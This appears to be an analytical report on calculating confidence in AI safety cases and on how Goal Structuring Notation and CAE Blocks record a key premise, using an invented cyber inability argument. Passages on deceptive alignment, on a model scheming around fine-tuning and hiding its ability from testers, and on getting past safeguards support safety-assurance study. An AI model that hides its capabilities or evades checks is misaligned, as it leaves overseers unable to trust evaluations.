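Suppose the invented developer's experts are 99% confident that the model solved only 4 of the 40 tasks, but only 80% confident in each of the two side-claims, that the tasks are representative and that elicitation was full. Somebody deciding whether to release the model will want to know how much confidence that leaves in the claim above.

These percentages are degrees of belief, whereas the 4.9% bound on the model's success rate was part of a claim about the model. Bloomfield and Rushby call a calculation with degrees of belief "external" because it takes place outside the argument and doesn't change the claims.

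### Multiplying confidence and adding doubts

In their 2024 account of Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby offer two rules for carrying confidence up to a parent claim. Under the product rule, the assessor multiplies the confidence in everything the step depends on:

0.99 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.63

Under the "sum of doubts" rule, the assessor adds up the doubts (a doubt is 1 minus the confidence) and subtracts the total from 1:

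1 − (0.01 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.59

Because the step is deductive, the parent claim is true whenever the measured result and both side-claims are true. Confidence in the parent should therefore be at least the probability that all three are true, which depends on how much the doubts about them overlap.

| How the doubts are related | Chance that all three are true |
|---|---|
| They never occur together | 59% |
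| They are independent | 63% |
| They overlap as much as possible | 80% |

The product rule is correct if the doubts are independent. Adding the doubts does not require independence, because the chance that at least one thing is wrong cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. Barrett and colleagues write that it does, but that seems to be a mistake. Subtracting the sum from 1 gives the exact confidence if the doubts are mutually exclusive and a lower bound otherwise.

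The developer can also avoid assuming independence by asking its experts how confident they would be in the elicitation *if they knew that the tasks were representative and the result correct*. If they said 90%, and their 80% for the tasks also assumed that the result was correct, the product would be 0.99 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.71.

The 63% is the confidence that this argument provides. None of these figures is the probability that the model lacks the ability, since the model might lack it even if the argument fails.

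Both rules give large arguments low confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby consider steps with three subclaims and a side-claim, each deserving 99% confidence. One such step gives the parent claim 96% confidence. If every input to a step needs a similar step beneath it, confidence falls to 85% with two levels, 52% with three and about 7% with four. Summing the doubts instead gives zero confidence at four levels.

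A developer who carefully splits a side-claim in two can also lower the overall confidence, even though nobody has learned anything bad about the model. Suppose the experts had given 80% to the original side-claim and then gave 80% to each half. Confidence would drop from 79% to 63%. To be consistent, they should have given each half about 89%, if the halves are independent.

### One harness behind every task

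The developer might hope to recover some confidence from its end-to-end task, which the model failed 60 times. Suppose that test alone also gives 63% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby proposed in 2025 to multiply the doubts when diverse evidence bears on the same claim. Here that gives 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.14, so confidence rises to about 86%.

That figure is too high if one team ran both tests with the same harness and the same method of elicitation. There is then really only one side-claim about elicitation, and a 20% chance that it is false and both tests fail to support the claim. Even if the elicitation was full, each test has a 20.8% chance of failing for another reason (1 − 0.99 × 0.8). If those other reasons are independent, the combined confidence is:

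0.8 × (1 − 0.208²) ≈ 0.77

The developer could add a hundred more task suites and still not raise confidence above 80% if all the suites used the same harness and elicitation. A second team with its own tools would help more than another suite.

In ARC Prize's results for Astra, for example, changing the harness raised all five of the scores measured under the Standard harness, so those scores are not five separate signs of limited ability.

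Shared causes are easy to miss because the claims may look unrelated. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers argue that programs on one computer cannot interfere with each other by making two separate claims, that the programs are kept apart in time and that they are kept apart in memory. The same operating-system kernel may enforce both separations, so one fault in it could defeat both claims. Barrett and colleagues similarly point out that detecting new attacks, revising the safety case and shutting the system down may all depend on one team and one budget.

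When an argument needs several claims to be true together, as in the table above, they are more likely to all be true if the doubts about them overlap. Overlap reduces confidence when the developer is counting on one piece of evidence to make up for a weakness in another.

### Seven components at 99.3%

Barrett and colleagues, from a taskforce at Arcadia Impact, applied both rules to an expanded part of the UK template. In the original, Goemans and colleagues had linked evidence directly to the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Barrett and colleagues added argument steps between the evidence and the claim, with explicit side-claims and defeaters.

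In one branch, the company takes the system offline within seven days of a new kind of attack. In another, no past novel attack caused losses above $1 billion in the seven days after its detection, and a substitution is used to infer that an AI-enabled attack would not do so either. The substitution needs a side-claim that future attacks will resemble past ones, which is a questionable assumption about novel attacks. Barrett and colleagues don't present the sketch as a strong argument, and they note that it considers only monetary harm.

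The paper calculates confidence for the seven-day branch, which has seven components: three judgements of how well the evidence supports a claim, a side-claim for each, and a side-claim that the three stages follow one another without delay. It assigns illustrative confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% to the three pieces of evidence, and others to the side-claims. The product rule then gives about 20% confidence in the parent claim, and the sum of doubts gives zero.

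Barrett and colleagues next worked backwards from a target of 95% confidence. That allows a total doubt of 5%, or about 0.7% for each of the seven components, so each one needs 99.3% confidence. The product rule gives almost the same answer, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. They expect this to be very hard to reach, particularly for predictions such as whether executives will switch off a profitable system. The complete safety case would have many more components, and 95% might not be enough for a serious danger.

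This branch is about monitoring and withdrawal rather than inability, but the same arithmetic applies to the invented developer. If it is 99% confident in its measured result, it needs 98% confidence in each side-claim to reach 95% overall by the sum of doubts. Few people could honestly be 98% confident that the model was fully elicited when AISI found that all ten models it tested on capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

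### Fifty copies of one expert

One way to get the probabilities is the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them 40 roles such as macroeconomist and policy analyst. The panel went through up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points.

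They tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that were settled after the model's training data ended. By their measure, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. But a forecaster can be well calibrated while hardly distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones, and the panel's estimates were less extreme than the humans'.

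The panel then estimated how likely each of the UK template's defeaters was to hold.

| Defeater | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| Attackers' datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a system down | 67% |
| Evaluators choose biased tasks under pressure | 66% |
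| Developers cannot see all the improvements others make | 62% |
| A model schemes and gets around fine-tuning | 19% |

When Barrett and colleagues repeated the process ten times, the estimates had standard deviations of only 4 to 7 points. They see this reproducibility as an advantage over human experts, whose judgements can differ greatly. However, 50 copies of one model have the same training and probably miss many of the same things, so their agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right. Seven of the eight estimates also lie within 11 points of each other, so they give a developer little reason to treat one defeater as more likely than another.

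If these figures were taken literally and the defeaters were independent, there would be about a 1 in 3,700 chance that none of the eight holds. Barrett and colleagues don't use the figures this way because they expect developers to remove or reduce most of the defeaters before release. They use such estimates, together with how much damage each defeater would do and how much work it would take to settle, to decide which to investigate first.

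### Implausible results from plausible formulas

In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 methods of calculating confidence. Where they could, they first reproduced the inventors' example. They then changed some inputs, often to extreme values, and checked whether the answer still made sense. Keeping the inventors' formulas and argument structure made it harder to object that the method had been misapplied.

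In one of their tests, Graydon and Holloway varied the confidence in a side-claim of the kind that matters most here. They used an example by Zhao and colleagues in which a system is safe because engineers have eliminated hazards A and B, and the side-claim is that the list of hazards is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby later repeated the test with their own method, which multiplies by confidence in the side-claim.

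| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Confidence in safety, Zhao and colleagues' method | Confidence in safety, Bloomfield and Rushby's method |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.460% | 76.5% |
| 0.01% | 86.404% | 0.009% |

With Zhao and colleagues' method, an assessor could be practically certain that the list was incomplete and still report 86% confidence in safety. A developer using such a method could write out every side-claim and admit that none of them had support, and the final confidence figure would barely fall.

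Other methods hid a weak subclaim among strong ones. If 19 subclaims have high confidence and one has very little, averaging them still gives the parent claim a high figure. The average also depends on how the writer divides the argument. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger one into ten subclaims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%.

Graydon and Holloway found counterexamples for nine of the 12 methods, though Bloomfield and Rushby give the count as all 12. The lack of a counterexample does not show that the other three work, and for two of those, Graydon and Holloway had not reproduced an example either. They concluded that such methods need further validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

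Practitioners are sceptical too. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people about how they gain confidence in assurance cases. According to Barrett and colleagues, 13 had negative views of quantitative methods, five had no clear opinion and one was positive. Some doubted that anyone could reduce the varied information at the bottom of an argument to single numbers. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks, which model how claims depend on each other, and found that experts could give useful estimates for them.

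Bloomfield and Rushby give examples of problems with both verbal and numerical expressions of risk. In the Bay of Pigs invasion, people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently. In the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite their engineers' concerns about seals in cold weather.

### Numbers only for sound arguments

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the methods Graydon and Holloway criticised try to judge an argument's soundness and strength at the same time. In Assurance 2.0, assessors calculate confidence only after they have judged the argument sound and dealt with its defeaters. By then they would already have rejected an argument whose hazard list was almost certainly incomplete, or one with a very weak subclaim among 20.

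This answers the extreme examples better than the ordinary ones. Bloomfield and Rushby dismiss a side-claim at 0.01% as unsound but calculate with one at 85%, and they don't say how doubtful a side-claim must be before it no longer counts as true. The invented developer's 80% falls between those two figures. Their standard is that no credible doubt that could change the decision should remain. Underelicitation is a credible doubt and would change the decision, so the developer's argument should probably fail at the first stage, in which case nobody should have calculated the 63%.

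They also say the numbers are mainly for comparison. The invented developer might have money either to re-mark the model's answers or to improve its elicitation. Re-marking could raise the marking figure from 99% to 100%, which would take the product from 63% to 64%. Better elicitation could raise the elicitation figure from 80% to 95%, which would take the product to 75%. Elicitation remains the better investment even if all the original figures are somewhat wrong.

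Another use is to work out how much risk comes from the possibility that the argument is mistaken. Bloomfield and Rushby give this formula:

overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

Suppose the yearly chance of a serious attack is 0.1% if the invented developer's argument is right and 5% if it is wrong. With P at 63%, the overall risk is about 1.9%. Nearly all of that comes from the 37% chance that the argument is wrong, so lowering the 0.1% would barely reduce the overall risk.

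In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the product and sum of doubts for general use, because the results are so pessimistic and take little account of how an argument is built. They now choose a formula according to how the subclaims support the parent. For three subclaims at 90%, 85% and 80%, they get these results before allowing for a side-claim:

| Relation between the subclaims | Confidence in the parent |
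|---|---|
| Unknown (sum of doubts) | 55% |
| Independent, and all needed (product) | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before | 76% |
| Each covers an equal, separate part (average) | 85% |
| The strongest covers everything the others do | 90% |
| Diverse, with independent doubts | 99.7% |

The sequential example also needs conditional probabilities, which they set at 89% and 95%. They conclude that the original product of probabilities was correct for Barrett and colleagues' seven-day branch, because each stage depends on the success of the one before.

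The choice of formula can therefore matter more than the experts' estimates. An average is unsuitable for a claim that a model cannot help with *any* attack route, since that claim is true only if the subclaim for every route is true. With the figures above, confidence in the claim could not exceed 80%, the lowest confidence in any subclaim.

The revised method can still give odd results. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90%. Together they give 99.5%, but multiplying by 90% confidence in the side-claim that the methods are diverse and independent reduces this to 89.5%, which is lower than the confidence from testing alone. The testing still counts even if the side-claim is false, and allowing for that gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95% ≈ 99%. An assessor should therefore ask what support remains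 when a side-claim fails, and multiply by the confidence in the side-claim only if none remains.

Other researchers are still looking for better calculations. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. This could distinguish an expert who has seen evidence against full elicitation from one who has seen hardly any evidence, though both might say they are 80% confident. Bloomfield and Rushby think such methods are better suited to weighing evidence than to assessing the steps between claims.

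### Reviewing without numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby still treat logical soundness and the search for defeaters as the main tests of a case, with probabilities as an additional tool. A reviewer who distrusts the probabilities can sort the remaining doubts by how much harm they could do:

- **Significant:** the doubt is serious enough by itself that the developer must remove or reduce it.
- **Minor:** the doubt is acceptable alone, but many like it might not be.
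- **Manageable:** a group of minor doubts is small enough, in number and total severity, to accept.
- **Negligible:** even many such doubts would not matter.

In the invented case, the doubt about full elicitation is significant, because the test supports nothing if that side-claim is false. A suspicion that the software wrongly rejected one of the model's answers is minor. Two or three might be manageable, but ten, if correct, would close the gap between the model's score and the apprentice's.

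The reviewer can also list the team, harness and marking software that each side-claim depends on. Anything listed for more than one side-claim could make them fail together, and the reviewer can ask for one test that doesn't use it.

Barrett and colleagues provide a checklist of defeaters for cyber inability arguments, covering faulty reasoning, future changes, incomplete lists and psychological biases. Several of its examples closely fit the invented developer. In the example of circularity, an evaluation cited to support an inability claim was designed on the assumption that AI systems lack the ability. In the example of equivocation, "uplift" has a stricter meaning near the top of the argument than lower down. In the example of confirmation bias, a developer notices that it picked an unusually hard proxy task and replaces it with an easier one.

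Barrett and colleagues recommend using the checklist first within the team, then with colleagues who did not write the case, and finally with outsiders. Developers want their case to succeed, so the challengers should have the opposite goal. Barrett and colleagues cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. One participant thought the reviewers found it partly because they had no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

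Slides from NCC Group (2024), the company that owns Adelard, state that calculated belief is meant to "explore assessments and tradeoffs, not deliver verdict". The evaluators should give the verdict in a written statement, judging the system safe or unsafe on the basis of the case and other documents. For the invented developer, that statement should identify doubt about full elicitation as the doubt most likely to change the decision, and explain why the evaluators accepted or rejected it.

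## The same argument in Goal Structuring Notation

CAE Blocks requires the invented developer to write down the premise its argument depends on most: *any model that could lift a technical non-expert to apprentice level would have scored at least 14 of 40 in this test*. But many safety engineers would draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) instead. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. If a GSN diagram can leave out that premise, a reviewer might approve an inability argument without seeing its weakest part.

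Researchers at the University of York created GSN in the early 1990s and, like Adelard, drew heavily on Toulmin. A volunteer group within the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), the Assurance Case Working Group, now maintains it. The current definition is the group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). Adelard's *Goal structuring notation* also lists version 3 as the latest, and *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, 2025), a machine-readable description of GSN revised as late as January 2026, still uses it as the source. Adelard, the firm behind CAE, contributed to the GSN standard and supports GSN in its commercial software.

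### Six elements and two connectors

Core GSN, meaning GSN without its extensions, has six kinds of element.

| Element | Shape | What it contains | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | rectangle | a claim | The model cannot lift a technical non-expert to apprentice level. |
| Strategy | parallelogram | a description of how the goals below support the goal above | Argument by comparison with an apprentice's test score |
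| Solution | circle | a reference to evidence | Log of the model's attempts at the 40 tasks |
| Context | rounded box | a definition or background information, or a reference to it | An apprentice has one to three years of professional experience. |
| Assumption | oval marked A | a statement that the writer deliberately leaves unsupported | The developer will release the version it tested. |
| Justification | oval marked J | a reason for making a claim or choosing a strategy | Other developers also compare models with human baselines. |

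GSN connects elements with two kinds of arrow. A SupportedBy arrow, with a solid head, runs from a goal to the goals, strategy or solution that support it, or from a strategy to the goals below it. An InContextOf arrow, with a hollow head, links a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification. A strategy can't connect to a solution, so in core GSN you can't use a strategy node to explain the step from a piece of evidence to the claim directly above it.

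Rushby thinks the diagrams in the two notations differ mainly in their shapes and in the direction of their arrows, which in CAE point up towards the claim. He sees a bigger difference in how people use the notations. CAE users put more weight on the written justification for each step, which can be long, while GSN users rely more on the structure of the diagram to convey the argument.

The SupportedBy arrow has a surprisingly strong meaning. If two goals support a third, the diagram asserts that the truth of both is enough to establish the third:

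subgoals → goal

A step in CAE Blocks has the form side-claim → (subclaims → parent claim), where the side-claim is a premise from which the part in brackets follows. A core GSN diagram asserts the part in brackets without that premise, so its reader learns that the developer is committed to this inference, but not necessarily why.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group weakens this reading later in the same document. It advises reviewers that safety arguments are generally inductive and pass on the *probable* truth of their premises. A reader can't tell from an arrow whether the writer thinks the subgoals guarantee the goal or only make it likely.

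### The invented argument drawn twice

The part of the invented argument about the 40 short tasks is enough to show the difference. In CAE Blocks, it has these nodes:

- **Claim:** The model cannot lift a technical non-expert to apprentice level.
- **Argument:** Substitute a test result for a claim about real attacks.
- **Subclaim:** The model scored 4 of 40, below the apprentice's 14.
- **Side-claim:** Any model that could lift a technical non-expert to apprentice level would have scored at least 14 of 40 in this test.
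- **Evidence:** The log of the model's attempts, which supports the subclaim.

Below the side-claim are two more claims, that the tasks are representative and that elicitation was full. The invented developer has no evidence for either, and the diagram makes that obvious. (The evidence step has a side-claim of its own, about provenance.)

In core GSN, the developer could draw this:

- **Goal 1:** The model cannot lift a technical non-expert to apprentice level.
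- **Strategy:** Argument by comparison with an apprentice's test score.
- **Goal 2:** The model scored 4 of 40, below the apprentice's 14.
- **Solution:** The log of the model's attempts, which supports Goal 2.
- **Context:** Definitions of "technical non-expert" and "apprentice", attached to Goal 1.

The diagram is valid core GSN, but it omits the premise that a capable model would have passed. Every branch ends in evidence, so the argument looks finished. The developer could even delete the strategy and link Goal 1 directly to Goal 2, because strategies are optional. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group points out that an argument always has an underlying strategy, even if the writer leaves it implicit.

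### Finding a place for the missing premise

Suppose the invented developer notices the gap and wants to fill it with a claim. A solution can't make the claim, because it only refers to evidence. A strategy describes the step, but the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns against putting claims there. The goals below a strategy can't properly support a claim inside it, so the claim stays "undeveloped, and unacknowledged".

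A context is also the wrong place for an assumption. In one of the working group's examples of misuse, a goal gives a system's yearly failure rate, and a context attached to it reads "System X has no common mode failures", meaning that no single cause can make several parts fail together. The working group would prefer to present this statement as an assumption, because it is more than background information.

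An assumption fits the logic exactly. When a writer attaches one to a strategy, the diagram asserts that the subgoals are enough to support the goal provided that the assumption is true:

assumption → (subgoals → goal)

A side-claim can be written in GSN as an assumption attached to the strategy. But GSN defines an assumption as a statement without support, so the developer can't put evidence beneath it. The assumption also applies to the whole argument below the strategy, whereas a side-claim belongs to one step.

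The working group introduces assumptions with the example "All credible hazards have been identified", which it attaches to a strategy of arguing that engineers have eliminated every hazard. A GSN writer who follows this example has to state the assumption but doesn't have to support it. Bloomfield and Rushby would make the same statement a side-claim and expect evidence for it.

The remaining option is for the developer to add the premise as Goal 3, next to Goal 2 and below the same strategy. The step is then deductive, because Goal 1 must be true if Goals 2 and 3 are both true. The developer can support Goal 3 with further goals about representative tasks and full elicitation. Until it has evidence for those goals, it can draw a hollow diamond below each one, GSN's symbol for an undeveloped line of argument.

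Core GSN can therefore express everything in the CAE version, but it has no mark to distinguish Goal 3 from Goal 2. In a diagram with a hundred rectangles, a premise about what all capable models would do looks the same as a report of one model's score. The developer can partly compensate by rewording the strategy, for example as "Argument from the model's score and the test's ability to detect a capable model", which describes the approach without making a claim.

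The table compares the three ways of writing down the premise.

| | Side-claim in CAE Blocks | Assumption in core GSN | Goal in core GSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the premise? | attached to the step | in an oval beside the strategy | in a rectangle below the strategy |
| Does the notation require it? | yes, unless the subclaims are enough by themselves | no | no |
| Can it have its own evidence? | yes | no | yes |
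| Can a critic attack it directly? | yes, with a defeater | only with an extension to GSN | only with an extension to GSN |

Plain CAE doesn't require the premise either, so the advantage comes from CAE Blocks, not from CAE's three kinds of node. Switching to GSN wouldn't have prevented the missing argument step that Feakins and colleagues criticise in the UK template, because core GSN also allows a goal to connect directly to a solution. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group treats making this connection too early as a common error. In its example, the goal is that a plant has met a requirement for several layers of defence, with only a reference to the plant's design below it.

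### Separate arguments about confidence

Few GSN users now have to work with the core notation alone. According to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), version 3 added notation for confidence arguments. The writer draws a small solid square, called an assurance claim point, on an arrow to show that a separate argument explains why readers should have confidence in that link. The separate argument can be in the same diagram, another diagram or ordinary text. Rushby included a diagram of claim points in his 2015 report, before the standard adopted them.

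The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group illustrates confidence arguments with the safety case for a hypothetical insulin pump. One of them is about whether engineers can trust the pump's design document. For each remaining doubt, such as that the word processor might have corrupted the document, the group considers whether there is any evidence that the problem has occurred and how much it would weaken the safety case if it had. The doubt about the word processor is acceptable because nobody has reported such faults in it, and tests of the finished pump should reveal any error in the document.

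The invented developer could put a claim point on the arrow between Goal 1 and the strategy, where it covers all the support for Goal 1. Asking the same two questions about its main doubts would give this:

| Remaining doubt | Evidence that the problem has occurred | Effect on the argument if it has |
|---|---|---|
| The testers' tools were too weak. | Has anyone raised a similar model's score with better tools? | The argument fails if better tools would raise the score from 4 to 14. |
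| The tasks do not measure help to a non-expert. | Has a non-expert reached apprentice level with a low-scoring model? | The score no longer supports the claim. |

The pump's engineers can tolerate a doubt about the document because later tests would catch an error. The invented developer has no such backup, because if the model was underelicited on the 40 tasks, the end-to-end task would reveal this only if the testers had used better tools or prompts on that task. The two questions are worth asking because they help a reader find this weakness quickly.

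They don't guarantee that anyone will write down the premise, though. Each goal in the pump example is a claim that certain remaining doubts are "acceptable". A developer could follow this pattern for software versions, damaged files and marking errors, support each goal well, and never mention what a capable model would have scored. A side-claim is stricter because it must be strong enough to justify the step, and a reviewer can check whether it is. A list of acceptable doubts doesn't allow that check.

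Keeping the confidence argument separate makes the diagram much simpler for readers who only want to know how the developer gets from its tests to its conclusion. But it may move the most doubtful premise to a different page, in a section that a busy executive won't read.

GSN has another way to give the premise its own evidence. If a writer can't fit the reasons for a strategy into a justification, they can replace it with an away goal, which repeats a claim from another part of the safety case where it has a full argument beneath it. In its slides on version 3, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group uses this method in an example about software that controls an aircraft's fuel supply. The diagram has two claims about completeness:

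- Engineers have correctly identified all the system's hazards.
- They have completely and correctly identified the ways in which the software could contribute to each hazard.

The claim about hazards is an assumption, stated without support. The claim about the software is an away goal, with its own argument in a separate confidence module. Both premises would be side-claims in CAE Blocks, but in GSN the writer decides which of them to support with evidence.

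### Recording a critic's objection

Version 3 also added a "dialectic" extension for recording challenges to an argument. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group links it to Charles Haddon-Cave's criticism that safety cases were biased. Haddon-Cave led the inquiry into the 2006 loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan. To record a challenge, a critic adds a goal or a solution and draws a dashed arrow from it to the part of the diagram they dispute. If the challenge succeeds, a cross goes over that part. Somebody can then challenge the challenge in the same way.

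The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that it is "all too easy" to challenge valid evidence when the fault is in how the writer used it. A critic would make this mistake by attaching an objection about underelicitation to the invented developer's log instead of to the step from Goal 2 to Goal 1.

If a goal in GSN has only one supporting goal, a critic can attack the arrow between them. If it has several, the working group treats their arrows as a single inference that a critic can attack only as a whole. For example, if the invented developer adds a goal about the 60 failed attempts at the end-to-end task and leaves out the strategy, the critic has to insert a strategy into the developer's diagram to attack the inference.

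A challenge to the strategy also doesn't identify which premise is wrong. If the developer has written the premise as Goal 3, the critic can challenge it directly. For example, a model that scored 9 of 40 but did raise non-experts to apprentice level would refute Goal 3 but not Goal 2. The dialectic extension is therefore most useful to a critic when the developer has stated the premise that core GSN lets it omit.

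The names for challenges may confuse readers who know the CAE literature. Bloomfield and Rushby call a defeater rebutting if it attacks a claim and undercutting if it attacks a step. The working group's guidance on the dialectic extension classifies a challenge by its form, whatever its target. It calls a challenge rebutting if it is a goal with its own argument, and undercutting if it is a piece of evidence. Suppose a critic challenges Goal 1 by citing a trial in which non-experts using the invented model solved 15 of the 40 tasks. Bloomfield and Rushby would call this rebutting because it attacks a claim, but the GSN guidance would call it undercutting because it is evidence. The working group admits that its document uses the terms inconsistently and plans to fix this in the next version.

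GSN is also less definite about the effect of a successful challenge. In an example from the working group, a challenge defeats its target as soon as someone draws it, and the target recovers only if someone defeats the challenge. But the working group accepts that other users may treat a new challenge as an unresolved doubt. It leaves experts to judge how far defeat should spread to the goals above, and expects that authors will more likely rework the argument. In Clarissa, the prototype tool for Assurance 2.0, the claim above a defeated step automatically becomes unsupported. An invented GSN diagram could show a cross through its strategy and no mark on Goal 1, although Goal 1 had lost its only support.

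### Patterns that ask for the premise

Patterns may be GSN's best counterpart to CAE Blocks. A pattern is a reusable argument with placeholders that the writer fills in for a particular system. Rushby contrasts patterns, which cover whole arguments, with CAE Blocks, which cover single steps. He thinks the conditions for validity are harder to state for a whole argument, and that this is why pattern writers supply "critical questions" for users to consider.

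A safety engineer could write a pattern for inability arguments that includes this goal:

*Any model that could {cause the harm} would have scored at least {threshold} on {test suite}.*

A GSN writer has to fill in or remove every placeholder before delivering an ordinary finished argument. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group also says that a pattern should come with a description of its assumptions and of the work that remains after someone applies it.

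Such a pattern would require more of the developer than CAE Blocks does. A substitution in CAE Blocks needs a side-claim, but a careless developer could just write "the test is appropriate". With the pattern, the developer would have to state what a capable model would have scored. However, the pattern would help only with the kind of argument it was written for, whereas the blocks apply to any argument.

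Version 3 also lets a writer publish a pattern as a finished argument if a table of values accompanies it. This would suit a developer that needs the same argument for many combinations of attacker, method and target. Each row would give the attacker, the harm, the test and the threshold, so a reviewer could compare all the thresholds on one page. But the writer could easily fill in twenty rows without asking whether the premise was equally plausible in each.

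### One elicitation argument for several claims

GSN also lets writers divide a large safety case into modules. The invented developer might have one module arguing that its testers elicited the model's full capabilities. Its arguments about cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI research could then each cite that module's claim as an away goal, so the developer would need to argue for it only once.

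A writer who cites an away goal also asserts that it holds in the new setting, which may be false. The invented developer's testers might have matched what a non-expert could do with $1,000 and several weeks, which supports a claim about non-experts. If a colleague cites the same goal in an argument about an intelligence service, its wording stays the same, but the elicitation was far from full by that standard. Rushby complained in 2015 that tools did not check whether the people who wrote a claim and the people who used it meant the same thing.

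If someone discovers that the testers' harness lacked an important tool, the links to the shared module show which other arguments depend on it. With three separate documents, each containing its own paragraph on elicitation, someone could correct one and forget the other two.

CAE also has modular features, which Rushby describes as built on GSN's, so the same worry about mismatched settings applies to both notations. GSN's supporters still sometimes count modules as an advantage over CAE.

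### What a shared file format can carry across

The Object Management Group, which sets standards for the software industry, publishes the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM). A metamodel describes the kinds of elements and links that a file or diagram may contain. Some contributors to the GSN standard also worked on SACM, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group publishes a metamodel of GSN that relates it to SACM. Rushby found in 2015 that many drawing tools supported SACM for exchanging files.

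Translating the invented argument by hand from CAE Blocks to GSN turns the claims into goals, the argument node into a strategy, the evidence into a solution and the side-claim into another goal. The translation keeps every statement, but the reader can no longer see at a glance which goal was the side-claim.

Translating the argument from core GSN to CAE Blocks leaves the side-claim blank, though Goal 1, the strategy, Goal 2 and the log all have counterparts. A person has to write the side-claim, because a file format can only preserve premises that the author wrote. Two people might write different things. One might put "the tasks are representative", which isn't enough to justify the step because it leaves out elicitation. Another might put "a capable model would have scored at least 14", which is enough.

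The two notations can express the same argument, but they require the writer to state different things. Rushby criticizes both because parts of their meaning are undefined or depend on the tool. One of his examples is a claim that makes sense only if another is true, such as "x/y is greater than 3", which is meaningless if y is zero. He suggests that readers of each subclaim in a step assume the earlier ones are true. This rule would also settle what an expert means by "80% confident that elicitation was full". If the claim that the tasks were representative came first, the 80% would be conditional on that claim.

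The two notations differ less in practice than on paper, because people don't always follow the stricter rules. The CAE templates by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues often omit side-claims, which leaves the same gap as in the core GSN version of the invented argument. But a reviewer who knows CAE Blocks can ask where the side-claim is at every step, while a reviewer who checks only whether a core GSN diagram follows the rules has no reason to ask.

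The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group recommends that GSN reviewers first check that the argument is comprehensible, well formed and fully expressed, and then judge whether its premises are strong enough to support the conclusion. It lists six things to consider, and each raises a problem, or at least a question, for the invented developer.

| Consideration | What a reviewer might find in the invented case |
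|---|---|
| Coverage | The 40 tasks test only the finding of vulnerabilities, but an apprentice can do more than that. |
| Dependency | If both tests used the same agent software, one missing tool could explain both results. |
| Definition | "Apprentice level" depends on the score of one apprentice. |
| Directness | The model worked alone, but the claim is about a person using it. |
| Relevance | The developer may have changed the model since the test. |
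| Robustness | The model would have to solve ten more tasks to match the apprentice. |

A reviewer who worked through this table would find most of the argument's flaws, and checking directness in particular would reveal the missing premise. With GSN, the question of that premise therefore comes up when someone reviews the argument, while with CAE Blocks it comes up when someone writes it. Earlier is better, because a developer that sees the gap while planning its tests can still change them, whereas by the time of the review it may already have a release date.

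How much this matters depends on how people use the notations, which an experiment could measure. Researchers could give the same test reports to engineers trained in each notation and count how many state the premise that a capable model would have passed. They could then remove that premise from finished diagrams and count how many reviewers notice. The experiment should include GSN with a good pattern as a third condition, because researchers might otherwise attribute to training in CAE Blocks an effect that any specific prompt would produce.

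### An AI safety case in GSN

Feakins and colleagues have published a GSN case study about a leading AI system. The top goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The two hazardous events they consider are deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but has others, and the model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They argue that developers have controlled each through measures taken during development, at deployment and afterwards, and they end each line of argument in evidence.

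This is an argument from safeguards and careful development, not an inability argument. Feakins and colleagues, in their example of a risk analysis for weapons, accept that a developer can't completely remove the relevant information from so much training text. They propose training the model on human feedback and adding deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The argument therefore doesn't need the premise that a capable model would have failed to hide its ability from the testers.

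An argument from safeguards needs a similar premise wherever its evidence is that testers tried and failed to get past a safeguard. The premise is that anyone able to get past the safeguard would have done so in the test. This could be false if, for example, the testers tried only well-known tricks, or had an afternoon when an attacker would have a month. A developer that switches from showing inability to relying on safeguards therefore still has to argue from failed attempts, in this case by the testers rather than the model.

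The top of the argument also depends on the list of hazardous events being complete. Feakins and colleagues say that they cover only two of many possible events, which is reasonable for an illustration. In a real safety case, a developer who drew arrows from the top goal to these two events alone would be claiming that controlling them was enough to prevent catastrophe. The developer would have to extend the list and argue that it was complete. GSN would allow the developer to write "we have identified all hazardous events" as an assumption, without giving any evidence for it.

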